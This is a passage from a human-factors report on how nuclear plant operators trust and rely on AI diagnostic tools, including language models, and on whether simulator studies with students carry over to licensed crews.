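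An explanation is worth including only if it shortens the operator's check by at least the time it takes to read. A sentence that names the two readings to look at might do that, but a paragraph that fluently restates the diagnosis will not, and it may persuade the operator to skip the check. An operator with two minutes may also have time to ask the tool only one follow-up question.

### VIPER and its maintenance engineers

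VIPER, a tool from Idaho National Laboratory, combines charts, confidence figures and a language model in one interface. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes its development with the US utility PSEG. VIPER monitors the pumps that circulate cooling water at two plant sites and diagnoses problems such as waterbox fouling, in which debris clogs the chambers that the water passes through. It is intended for maintenance engineers and analysts, not the operators on shift.

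The first version, from 2022, showed the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it. The engineers who tried it wanted to check the input data and follow the diagnosis the way they would reach one themselves. The team added a chart of feature contributions and historical context, including a plot that shows where a current temperature difference falls among past values. In the terms used above, the engineers could see the model's confidence in the first version but asked for a better view of the equipment.

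The current version also has a help tab in which a language model answers questions about the diagnosis. An automatic check rates how well source material supports each claim, and the tab shades the text accordingly. This is a sensible way to show which sentences are less well supported, and it helps most when the user has time to read the source. But a sentence can agree with a document and still be wrong about the pump in front of the engineer, and the shading gives the engineer one more thing to interpret.

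Walker and colleagues demonstrated VIPER to plant staff at a company exhibition and asked for their opinions, with up to 24 people answering each question. When asked what was unnecessary, 17 of 22 said nothing was. Others asked for more, such as vibration readings, normal limits and an estimate of the time to failure. The team's main conclusion about content was that the more information the interface provides, the better.

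The survey can't support that conclusion for a control room, and barely supports it for maintenance. The demonstrations lasted two to five minutes, and nobody had to diagnose anything. People who look briefly at a screen have little reason to call any of it unnecessary, because they don't have to read it under pressure. Fouling also develops slowly enough for an engineer to open another chart or call a colleague. Three people suggested showing an overview first and details on request, which would suit operators better.

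The team acknowledges a drawback of automating information gathering. Sensors can replace inspections, but a worker on a round might also notice a leaking pipe unrelated to the pump. This is a small example of Bainbridge's point, because the software takes over the task that designers defined but leaves out something useful that people did along the way.

Walker and colleagues also asked which of two future experiments mattered more. One would compare maintenance decisions with and without the model's diagnosis, since they think it is still unclear whether the diagnosis helps at all. The other would compare trust in three versions: the diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with the equipment's signals, and the diagnosis with signals and explanations of the model. Seven people chose the trust experiment and five the decision experiment. Several of the seven suggested letting users reach their own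 conclusion before seeing the diagnosis, which the CISC team also recommended.

The three-version design would work well in a control-room simulator, with some changes. Each operator would need a time limit taken from the plant, and the team would have to score diagnoses and plant outcomes as well as trust. Half the runs, in a varied order, should include a false diagnosis with a realistic cause, such as a faulty sensor or a fault missing from the tool's list. If explanations of the model help only when the diagnosis is right, operators could do without them. If the signals alone help operators catch the false diagnoses, the screen space should go to the signals.

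## Trust, reliance and calibration

Operators need to believe the tool's correct diagnoses to benefit from them, and to doubt its false ones in time to catch them. Researchers study both as trust, but some use the word for an attitude and others for a behaviour or a property of the machine, so results that seem to conflict may concern different things.

### What the terms mean

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. On the methanol tank, the operator is uncertain because the screen does not show the fault itself, and vulnerable because the wrong action can shut the plant down. In a laboratory task where a wrong answer has no consequences, people can rate a tool highly without having to trust it.

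Trustworthiness is how well the tool actually performs. Bye points out that engineers who ask whether they can trust an algorithm are usually asking about its trustworthiness. An operator's trust can differ from it, since an operator may believe a tool that gives wrong answers or doubt one that is always right.

Reliance is whether the operator follows the advice, checks it or sets it aside. Trust influences reliance, but so do time pressure and self-confidence. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it. An overloaded operator may also follow a diagnosis they doubt because checking it would take too long. In a 1994 study of a simulated process-control task, John Lee and Neville Moray found that people tended to use the automatic controller when they trusted it more than their own manual control. A recruit could therefore rely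 on a tool too much, and an experienced operator could rely on it too little.

Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Researchers also write about "appropriate", "warranted" and "justified" trust, terms that all appear in a systematic review by Mehrotra et al. (2024). Lee and See argue that trust should not only match trustworthiness on average, but also rise and fall with the tool's capability (resolution) and attach to particular functions and situations (specificity).

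Suppose a tool is right 98% of the time about a lost nitrogen supply and 60% of the time about a failed temperature controller during an alarm flood, and that the two faults are equally common. An operator who expects the tool to be right 79% of the time is calibrated on average, but will waste time doubting it about the nitrogen fault and trust it too much during the flood, when mistakes are most dangerous.

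Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the standard names to the two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, and disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who work with it.

Operators can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Operators can make the same errors with a diagnosis panel, although the setting is different.

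Training does not correct every case of misuse or disuse, because the causes differ. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) describes three causes. Operators may not realise that they can choose between the automation and their own method, they may misjudge which would do better, or they may knowingly pick the worse option, for example because they like diagnosing faults themselves. Telling operators how often the tool is right helps only those who have misjudged it.

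Lee and See also distinguish three bases of trust: the automation's record (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). An operator who knows only that the tool has been right for six months cannot predict its first mistake, but one who knows that it can choose only from a fixed list of faults can expect trouble when the symptoms look unfamiliar. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe trust as developing in stages, beginning with a mental model accurate enough for the operator to understand and predict the system.

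### Asking operators how much they trust the tool

Researchers most often use the questionnaire from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). People rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system".

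Jian and colleagues built the scale from words related to trust and distrust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first judged which words had to do with trust. Next, 120 people at the university rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust, whether in general, between people or towards automated systems. Another step had 30 people compare 30 of the words in pairs. The scale's 12 statements come from the word clusters found in the comparisons of the ten people who had automated systems in mind, though no participant at any stage was judging a machine they had used.

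Ratings of trust and distrust were strongly negatively correlated (−0.95 for automated systems), and the team concluded that the two are opposites. But the ratings were of words, so the correlation shows only that a word that suggests trust, such as "reliability", does not also suggest distrust. It leaves open whether an operator can feel both about the same tool. The expert review in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) adds that the team did not report how it turned the words into statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements as items.

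The question affects the score. Researchers who treat trust as one dimension reverse the unfavourable answers and average all twelve:

Trust = [sum of favourable answers + sum over unfavourable answers of (8 − x)] / 12

A hypothetical operator relies on the tool for sensor faults but is wary of it in alarm floods, and answers 6 to all twelve statements. The score is (42 + 10) / 12 = 4.3. An operator with no opinion who answers 4 throughout scores 4.0. The scores are nearly identical, although the first operator's attitude is more useful.

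Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale in an online experiment with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy chatbots and automated vehicles. A single trust score fitted the answers poorly, and the scale reached acceptable quality only when the team treated trust and distrust as separate. Plant operators might answer differently because they would be rating a system they use in their own work. Reporting the two scores separately takes no extra effort, though, and would reveal the wary operator in the example.

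Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found that the scale also skews towards positive ratings. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that operators trust a tool, although a difference between two versions of the tool can still be informative if both groups answered the same questions in the same order. The statement about familiarity is also a problem, because operators who have learned a tool's faults over a year of use will rate themselves as very familiar with it, which raises their trust score.

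Air traffic control has its own questionnaire, the SHAPE Automation Trust Index, which its developers refined in focus groups with controllers. Robert Hoffman and colleagues wrote a newer scale for AI systems, which performed well when Scharowski's team tested it on the same 1,485 people. With either questionnaire, evaluators can't tell whether a trust score is appropriate until they know how good the tool is, since high trust is a bad result if the tool is wrong four times in ten. The CISC team, for example, collected trust ratings from its AI group but had no false diagnoses to compare them with.

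Trust also depends on things other than accuracy. *Trustworthiness and Trust*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), cites a meta-analysis in which an AI system's perceived personality, human-likeness and reputation predicted trust, as did its performance. A language model that writes in a calm, professional tone may therefore earn a higher trust score than a blunt classifier that is right more often.

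A high trust score does not prove over-reliance. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards everyday machines noticed 53% of automation failures in one condition, compared with 19% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest, as an idea for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

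A simpler and more direct question is how often the operator expects the tool to be right about a particular kind of fault. If the operator says 95% and the true figure is 80%, the operator overestimates the tool by 15 percentage points. This measures only what the operator believes, so evaluators also have to count what operators do with the tool's diagnoses.

### Counting what operators accept

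In a hypothetical evaluation, three crews each receive 100 diagnoses from a tool that is right 80% of the time, and the evaluators record which diagnoses each crew accepts.

| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted (of 80) | 76 (95%) | 68 (85%) | 64 (80%) |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted (of 20) | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) | 16 (80%) |
| All diagnoses accepted (of 100) | 92 | 72 | 80 |
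| Sound decisions (of 100) | 80 | 84 | 68 |
| d′ | 0.80 | 1.88 | 0 |

A sound decision means accepting a right diagnosis or rejecting a wrong one. Crew C accepts right and wrong diagnoses equally often, so its decisions are no better than accepting diagnoses at random at the same rate. It looks best calibrated if one compares only its overall acceptance rate with the tool's accuracy, because both are 80%.

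The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people pick out faint signals. It is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of right diagnoses that the crew accepts, F is the share of wrong ones it accepts, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% has z = 0, 84% has z of about 1, and 16% has z of about −1. For crew A, z(0.95) = 1.64 and z(0.80) = 0.84, so d′ is 0.80. For crew B, z(0.85) = 1.04 and z(0.20) = −0.84, so d′ is 1.88.

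Crew A can tell right from wrong advice to some extent, but it accepts advice so readily that it catches only four of the 20 mistakes. It makes 80 sound decisions, no more than it would have made by accepting everything. Crew B rejects 12 correct diagnoses, which counts as under-reliance, but it catches 16 mistakes and makes the most sound decisions.

Accepting a wrong diagnosis is usually worse than rejecting a correct one. A crew that rejects a correct diagnosis has to find the fault itself, which takes perhaps two minutes, but a crew that accepts a wrong one may enter the wrong procedure and trip the reactor. Because d′ weights the two errors equally, evaluators should publish the acceptance rates for correct and wrong diagnoses alongside it.

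Twenty wrong diagnoses are too few to estimate d′ precisely. The approximate 95% interval is 1.2 to 2.6 for crew B and 0.0 to 1.6 for crew A, so the intervals overlap even though the crews behaved very differently. Most of the uncertainty comes from the wrong diagnoses, and adding 80 right ones would barely narrow the intervals. The intervals also assume that each decision is independent, but a crew that has just caught a mistake will probably look harder at the next diagnosis. If a crew accepts no wrong diagnoses, z has no finite value, and the usual correction is to add half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total. For 0 out of 20, that gives 0.5 / 21, or about 2.4%.

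A few other points affect how to read the result:

- A crew's d′ depends on how plausible the wrong diagnoses are. Any crew will reject a diagnosis of pump failure if the pump is visibly running.
- Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is not the same as finding the right one, so the crew's final diagnosis needs its own score.
- A crew may accept a diagnosis because it had already reached the same conclusion, which is agreement and not reliance.

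To separate agreement from reliance, evaluators can ask operators for a diagnosis before showing them the tool's, then count how often they switch. Scharowski and colleagues mention this kind of count as a more objective measure of reliance than a questionnaire. The most revealing count is how often people abandon a correct answer for the tool's wrong one. In a trial of a computerised diagnostic system, doctors did this in 6% of cases. Even a low rate matters, because the tool caused these errors in people who already had the right answer. Kim made the same count in his study of language models.

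### Rare faults and false warnings

Operators sometimes ignore a warning system that its makers describe as 95% accurate, and they can be right to do so. Suppose a tool warns in 95% of cases where a particular fault is present (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of cases where the fault is absent (its specificity). If the fault is present in 1% of the cases the tool checks, only about 16% of its warnings are correct.

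In 10,000 cases there are 100 faults, and the tool gives a warning for 95 of them. It also gives a false warning in 5% of the other 9,900 cases, which is 495. Of the 590 warnings, only 95 are true:

P(fault | warning) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

A well-calibrated operator expects about one warning in six to be real. An operator who takes "95% accurate" in the manual to mean that 95% of warnings are real is overtrusting the tool. To make even half the warnings real, the designers would have to cut false warnings to just under 1% of fault-free cases. When the tool gives no warning, it is almost always right (9,405 times out of 9,410), so an operator has good reason to trust it then and to check when it does give one.

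A second source is a useful check if it is independent of the tool. If another instrument with the same error rates also indicates the fault, the probability of a fault rises from 16% to 78%. If that instrument uses the same sensor as the tool, the probability stays at 16%, because both will make the same errors.

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say this often happens because designers ignore how rare the event is when they set the threshold. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which deals with cockpit traffic displays, adds that the problem gets worse when designers also insist on missing almost no events. Missing fewer events requires a lower threshold, which for a rare event mostly produces more false warnings. Operators then learn to ignore the system, including its true warnings.

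False warnings may also affect how operators respond when the tool is silent. An operator's response to a warning should depend only on how often warnings are true, and the response to silence only on how often silence is justified. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley reported in 2007 that misses affected only people's willingness to rely on silence, whereas false alarms reduced this as well as their willingness to act on warnings. The false warnings in the example could therefore lead operators to distrust the tool's silence, even though they have good reason to trust it.

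A tool that names the cause of an alarm faces a milder version of the base-rate problem, because something is already known to be wrong. But the problem remains for each rare fault the tool can name. If a fault causes one disturbance in a hundred, a classifier that names it will usually be wrong unless it names that fault falsely even less often. Training runs can hide this, because engineers often simulate every fault equally many times.

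### How good an imperfect aid has to be

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) reviewed 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids, comparing each aid's reliability with how much people gained or lost by using it. The benefit disappeared at about 70% reliability, and below that point people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more when the workload was high, presumably because busy people rely on the aid regardless of how reliable it is.

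*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites their work for a slightly higher limit of 75%, which it equates with a d′ of 1.35, and notes that people may keep depending on an aid below that limit. Here d′ measures how well the aid itself separates events from non-events. The conversion assumes that the aid errs equally in both directions, detecting 75% of events and giving false alarms for 25% of non-events, so d′ = 0.67 + 0.67.

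An accuracy of 70% is a poor pass mark for a diagnostic tool, because most of the aids in this line of research made a judgement with two possible answers, where guessing is already right half the time. A classifier that picks the correct fault out of forty 70% of the time does far better than guessing, and an operator might gain a lot from it if it presents its answers as suggestions to test. The accuracy a tool needs also depends on the operator. Someone who correctly diagnoses 90% of faults alone does worse by following a tool that is right 85% of the time. A tool that gets every familiar fault right and every unfamiliar one wrong may also average 85%, so the average doesn't show which faults it misses.

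An imperfect aid does less harm if people can still see the raw data. In an experiment with pilots, a display that warned of other aircraft was right 83% of the time. Correct warnings improved the pilots' estimates of how close the aircraft would pass, and wrong warnings did not make those estimates worse. The pilots seemed to inspect the raw data more closely after a warning. However, the warnings also led them to underestimate the time left before the aircraft were closest.

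People also benefit too little from good aids. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which participants made a two-way judgement on each trial, with and without an aid that had a d′ of 3 and displayed a confidence level for its judgement. They performed poorly with the aid, close to the level predicted by the least efficient of the modelled ways of combining two opinions. Pairs of people combined their opinions much more efficiently.

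Suppose an unbiased aid has a d′ of 3 and a person working alone has a d′ of 1.5. When both answers are equally common, the aid is right about 93% of the time and the person 77%. Combining their judgments perfectly gives a d′ of √(3² + 1.5²) = 3.35, or 95% correct. The person can therefore gain 16 percentage points by following the aid, and only two more by weighing it perfectly against their own opinion. Someone who keeps overruling the aid loses most of the 16-point gain.

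People who depend on aids that no longer help and people who overrule aids that are nearly always right may both be adjusting their reliance too little to the quality of the aid. Lee and See would call this poor resolution. However, the tasks were brief laboratory judgements, whereas licensed operators have months to learn how good a tool is and can discuss it with colleagues. Operators also get less feedback, because a plant has few serious disturbances.

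### The first wrong answer

Operators who have seen a tool succeed many times will not expect its first mistake. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied this first failure in a simulated process-control task. Participants diagnosed faults with an aid that gave correct advice for several trials, then unexpectedly gave one group wrong advice and another group none. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

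While the aid was right, participants diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and reported a lower workload. When it failed, all three worsened. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People who received no advice took longer and made somewhat more errors, but they at least knew they had to go back to the readings.

This evidence is useful because the task resembles control-room work and the failure was a surprise. However, the result depends on a single trial per person, since a first failure can happen only once, and the participants were not plant operators. A missing answer did less harm than a wrong one, which suggests that when a fault is not on a classifier's list, the classifier should show that nothing fits instead of naming the closest candidate.

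Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray (1996) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant whose automatic pump sometimes misbehaved. Any sign of incompetence in the pump lowered trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's output. People used the automation when they trusted it and switched to manual control when they did not. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component but not to separate components.

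For a diagnostic tool, this means that a trivial error, such as a misspelled valve name, could make operators doubt the diagnosis as well. Their doubt can be reasonable, since carelessness in one part of a program may indicate carelessness in another. However, according to *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which reviews this research, errors leave trust largely unaffected if people already know what the system can and cannot do. An operator who has learned in training that the tool misdiagnoses two simultaneous faults will see such a failure as confirming what they were told.

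### Explanations, confidence figures and deciding first

Designers have tried several remedies for over-reliance. A remedy can work by making people better at recognising wrong advice or less willing to accept any advice, but only the first raises d′.

Suppose crew A takes a course on the dangers of automation. Afterwards it accepts eight of the 20 wrong diagnoses instead of 16, but only 57 of the 80 right ones instead of 76. Over-reliance has halved, but d′ is still 0.8, so the crew is no better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. It accepts eight fewer wrong diagnoses and rejects 19 more right ones, so the course was worthwhile only if accepting a wrong diagnosis does at least 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In a nuclear plant, the ratio may well be higher than that.

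**Explanations.** In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people more likely to rely on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The participants were members of the public answering general questions, but the result still fits the case for giving operators reasons they can check against the gauges.

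In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*, participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with automated advice. Some saw whether the automation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When confidence was lower, they accepted less of the wrong advice but also less of the right advice, and they took longer. Overall, they did no better than participants who saw no confidence information. Confidence information can help operators tell right advice from wrong only if the tool's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

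*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides the strongest evidence that slowing people down can help. It tested designs that make people think before accepting advice, for example by having them answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Among 199 participants doing a task about meal ingredients, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A team that chooses between versions of a diagnostic tool by usability scores could therefore discard the safest one.

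An experiment with professionals is less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. This looks more like crew A after its course than like crew B. People tend to defend an answer once they have committed to it, and a supervisor who has announced a diagnosis to the crew might defend it harder than a radiologist working alone.

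The spacecraft experiment by Srivastava and colleagues suggested that what people know when they decide may matter more than the order of steps. An operator could check the supply flow and the controller's mode in seconds before the diagnosis appears, whereas making a full diagnosis first would use up the two minutes the tool was meant to save.

Industrial operators rarely appear in this research. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) is a recent exception, a study of three experienced operators of a press line in a car factory. Each responded to four machine anomalies with two versions of a tool. One showed only warnings and error codes, and the other added causes, confidence cues and recommended actions. Apak reports that trust was more balanced with the explanations and varied more without them.

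Apak's study provides hardly any evidence. Apak used Jian's scale and NASA-TLX, and recorded response times and accuracy, but publishes none of the numbers. The paper also reports better situation awareness with the explanations, although it does not list awareness among its measures. The operators saw the same anomalies with both versions, so the second time they could recognise anomalies they had already worked out. Apak presents the study as exploratory and warns against generalising from it.

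Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea: deliberately using a language model's tendency to invent things. The system would give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them active. In a simulator this is sensible training, and it would also let operators practise checking the tool's advice, which they rarely need to do on shift. In a running plant it would make the tool less trustworthy in order to improve calibration, and better-calibrated operators would then be right to ignore more of its recommendations. There is also a danger that a planted error and a real one occur together.

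### Trust in language models

Language models raise all of these problems at once, because their answers are fluent whether or not they are right and because operators can ask them about anything. Nuclear plants have little research to guide them. Yamani and colleagues searched the human-factors literature for work on trust that would apply to language models at plants and found 41 papers: 21 on trustworthiness, nine on system performance, six on perceived risk and five on operator skill.

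Much of what they report comes from research on automation and AI in general. They say that researchers have not yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear plant operations relate to trust in language models. A year later, in July 2026, Bye was still asking whether operators would trust such a model when it fails and distrust it when it is right.

Findings on risk show why results from other settings may not apply to control rooms. Yamani and colleagues cite some studies in which higher stakes led people to rely on automation more, and others in which people used and trusted it less. In one study, people made more accurate decisions when the risk was higher but spent more time verifying the automation's answers. An operator two minutes from a reactor trip may not have that time, and could respond to the same danger by verifying less.

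Yamani and colleagues take up a formula from the US standards institute NIST:

T(u, s, a) = f(UTP(u), PST(u, s, a))

T is the trust that user u has in system s in context a. UTP is the user's general readiness to trust, and PST is how trustworthy the system seems to that user in that context. The word "seems" is the useful part, because trust responds to the impression a system makes. One suggestion is to describe the system by the sum of six attributes from a benchmark of language models: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics.

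A plain sum describes a diagnostic tool poorly because it would allow excellent privacy to make up for wrong diagnoses. Yamani and colleagues say that the weights need further research and suggest that more specific measures, such as how often the model invents facts, may describe trustworthiness better. For naming a fault in a control room, nearly all the weight should fall on whether the answer is right and stays right when a sensor fails.

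They see promise in retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up plant documents and bases its answer on them. This gives the operator a source to check, which reduced reliance on wrong answers in the experiment with 308 people. But, as with VIPER's shaded text, an answer can agree with its source and still be wrong about the plant. Yamani and colleagues add that too much retrieved information can hide the important message.

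How much trust is appropriate also depends on what operators use the model for. Bye asks whether a language model should present final diagnoses or help operators explore possible causes. With the same model, a crew that treats the output as a list of ideas to test against the instruments loses the time needed to rule out a wrong one, while a crew that treats the output as the diagnosis goes straight to the wrong procedure.

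In 2025, the Idaho team was running experiments on a simulated chat window for nuclear plant staff that colours the model's output by confidence. The team records behaviour, trust and eye movements, and plans to compare university students with the laboratory's employees. The employees should know more about plants than the students, but neither group is a licensed crew handling a disturbance. The vehicle experiment also gives the team a reason to report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. Otherwise, a colour scheme that simply makes everyone more cautious could look like an improvement in calibration.

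## Whether a study's results carry over to a real control room

Licensed crews are scarce and expensive, so most of the people in these experiments have never run a plant. The CISC volunteers had about an hour of training, and the spacecraft participants were members of the public. A utility needs to know which results would hold for its own operators.

External validity is how far a result would hold with other people, in other places and at other times. It is separate from internal validity, which is whether the tool caused the difference between two groups. CISC asked its AI group different questions from the other group, which is a problem of internal validity that recruiting licensed operators would not have fixed.

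Driving-simulator researchers also distinguish between absolute validity, where a simulator produces the same numbers as the road, and relative validity, where it only ranks conditions in the same order. Suppose students take 180 seconds to diagnose a fault alone and 120 with a tool, while operators take 90 and 70. The student study correctly shows that the tool helps, but none of its figures hold for operators. Its results are good enough for choosing between two screen designs, but not for deciding whether a crew can finish the diagnosis before the reactor trips.

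### Students and operators on Rancor

*Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) compared professionals with students on Rancor. This simplified reactor simulator, from Idaho National Laboratory and the University of Idaho, is run by one person with a mouse. Twenty professionals from Korean nuclear plants, all but one with a current licence, and 20 nuclear engineering students each ran three routine scenarios, such as a start-up, and three with a fault, such as a failed coolant pump.

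| Measure | Students | Operators | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (higher = harder) | 4.15 | 3.12 | 0.001 |
| Self-rated situation awareness (SART) | 18.2 | 20.2 | 0.027 |
| Errors per task | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.046 |
| Seconds per task | 5.15 | 4.79 | 0.15 |

Students made about 1.5 times as many errors, though both groups made fewer than one error per hundred tasks. The p-values for the group differences in awareness and errors are probably too small. Park and colleagues mark as significant the correlations that would be significant if all 240 runs were independent, but each person contributed six runs. If they made the same assumption when comparing the groups, those two differences might not be significant in an analysis that accounts for the repeated runs.

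Students and operators had similar average times but responded differently to faults. In routine scenarios, students took 5.6 seconds a task and operators 6.2. In fault scenarios, students took about 4.7 seconds and operators about 3.4, as inferred from the published averages. Both groups were faster in fault scenarios, so the student data have relative validity on that point, but operators' times fell by 45% and students' by only 15%.

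Workload was also related to errors differently in students and operators. Among students, runs with higher workload ratings tended to have more errors (a correlation of 0.49). Among operators, the correlation was 0.17, too weak to distinguish from zero. The Rancor results therefore support a link between workload and errors only for students. If a student trial showed that a diagnostic tool lowers both, it would not follow that a tool that lowers operators' workload also reduces their errors.

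### The NRC's test programme

Researchers at the NRC's Human Performance Test Facility, which began in 2012 with the University of Central Florida, make control-room work easier for students until the students find it about as demanding as operators find the real job. They call this "equal but different". Dickerson and Hughes Green (2025), in *Touchscreen Ergonomic Considerations*, report that the team removed 43% of the instruments and controls from the students' panels and replaced acronyms with plainer names.

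In *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) compared 71 students with 18 experts on the same touchscreen simulator. The two groups' workload scores did not differ significantly, and neither did their heart or brain measurements. The researchers concluded that trained novices can serve as models of expert operators.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, partly because one group had only 18 people. If NASA-TLX scores vary by about 16 points from person to person, which is typical for this programme, a comparison of 71 people with 18 will miss a real gap of 8 points about half the time. The published statistics also imply 93 participants across the three groups in the analysis, not the 119 listed. Because the team adjusted the students' task to produce a similar workload, a match shows only that the adjustment was about right, and students may still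 think differently from operators.

The same analysis included a third group of 30 experts, who followed a realistic 69-step emergency procedure on a full analog simulator. Twelve of them rated their overall workload as high, compared with six of the students and only one of the 18 experts on the touchscreens. Workload differed more between the two groups of experts than between experts and students. Both the simulator and the scenario changed between the two expert groups, so either could be responsible.

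In *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator*, Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) write that using novices restricted them to skill-based and rule-based tasks, which is the programme's most important limit for AI diagnosis. In Rasmussen's terms, skill-based work is practised action, such as adjusting a valve, and rule-based work is following a known procedure. Knowledge-based work is reasoning from an understanding of the plant when no rule fits, and novices don't have that understanding.

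The students checked whether an instrument was in the right state, watched a reading for changes, and operated controls. Results from these tasks should carry over reasonably well to questions such as whether operators can find the tool's panel or read its list. Noticing that the tool has named the wrong fault is knowledge-based work, which the programme deliberately left out, so its results don't justify testing wrong advice on students.

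### One person or a whole crew

Most experiments on diagnostic tools put one person at the screen, whereas nuclear plants rely on people checking one another. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* compares its student experiment on consent and exception with an earlier NRC study in which students worked in crews of three. Crew members rated their workload at 31, against 22 for people working alone, and the demand of listening to speech at 70, against 10. The people working alone also had software to carry out steps, so it is unclear how much of their lower workload came from automation rather than from having nobody to talk to.

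Even the NRC's crews were partly artificial, because an experimenter or a trained helper played the senior operator, who directs the others. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues explain in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust* that real operators can reach a good outcome by many paths, which makes runs hard to compare. A scripted supervisor keeps the runs alike but removes the person most likely to question a diagnosis, so a trial could underestimate how often a real crew would catch a false one. It could also miss cases in which a supervisor believes the tool and overrules an operator who doubts it.

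### The simulator

Simulators differ in how much of the plant they model (scope) and how closely they copy the control room (fidelity). A full-scope simulator models all the systems operators control. Dickerson and Hughes Green reproduce the NRC's definitions of fidelity, which include whether the displays look and work as they do in the plant, whether noise and lighting match, and whether the data have the right values and arrive with the right delays.

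When a diagnostic tool is tested in a simulator, the realism of its data deserves at least as much attention as the appearance and feel of the panels. If the simulator sends the tool a clean reading every second while the plant's computer sends a noisy one every ten seconds, the crew is testing a better tool than it will have in the plant. Evaluators can replay recorded plant data through the tool before the trial and add the noise and delays found in those recordings to the simulator.

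The controls can also distort results. The NRC's students picked the correct control less often on large touchscreens than on a desktop in two of the three kinds of task. Dickerson and Hughes Green warn that on a "glass-top" simulator, which shows pictures of panels on touchscreens, an examiner may be unable to tell whether a candidate lacks plant knowledge or made a mistake with a gesture. A trial of an AI tool has the same problem if it times the corrective action, so evaluators should record the times of the diagnosis and the valve movement separately.

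The NRC tested formerly licensed operators on a full analog simulator and a smaller digital one, and concluded that results from digital simulators can be "conditionally generalized" to analog control rooms. The conditions matter because the sources of workload can differ between the two even when the total does not. *Human Performance Analysis Depending on Operator Expertise* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2022) used a better design for judging whether results carry over. It tested students and operators on both Rancor and a more complex simulator, so the effects of the person and the simulator can be separated.

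### Scenarios

Rancor's scenarios include faults but don't test diagnosis very hard. Four of the six fault scenarios lead to the same procedure, a rapid shutdown, and the other two lead to a short emergency procedure followed by the rapid shutdown. In those four, a participant who blamed the wrong pump would still take the right action. Participants also rated the fault scenarios no harder than the routine ones (3.5 against 3.8, not a significant difference). Neither point undermines the comparison of people, but a tool that names faults could look harmless on Rancor even when it was wrong, because a wrong name would rarely lead to a wrong action.

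Scenarios for a diagnostic tool therefore need faults with similar symptoms and different remedies, such as the failed controller and the lost nitrogen supply on the methanol tank. They also need failed sensors, two faults at once, and faults that are not on the tool's list. The people who built the tool should not choose the scenarios, because they will tend to think of the faults they trained it on.

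A realistic frequency of faults is harder to reproduce. Participants in a simulator know that something will fail within minutes, while a crew on shift may go weeks without a serious disturbance. Participants are probably more alert as a result, so a trial will tend to overstate how quickly a crew would notice a fault or a bad diagnosis.

### Training and length of use

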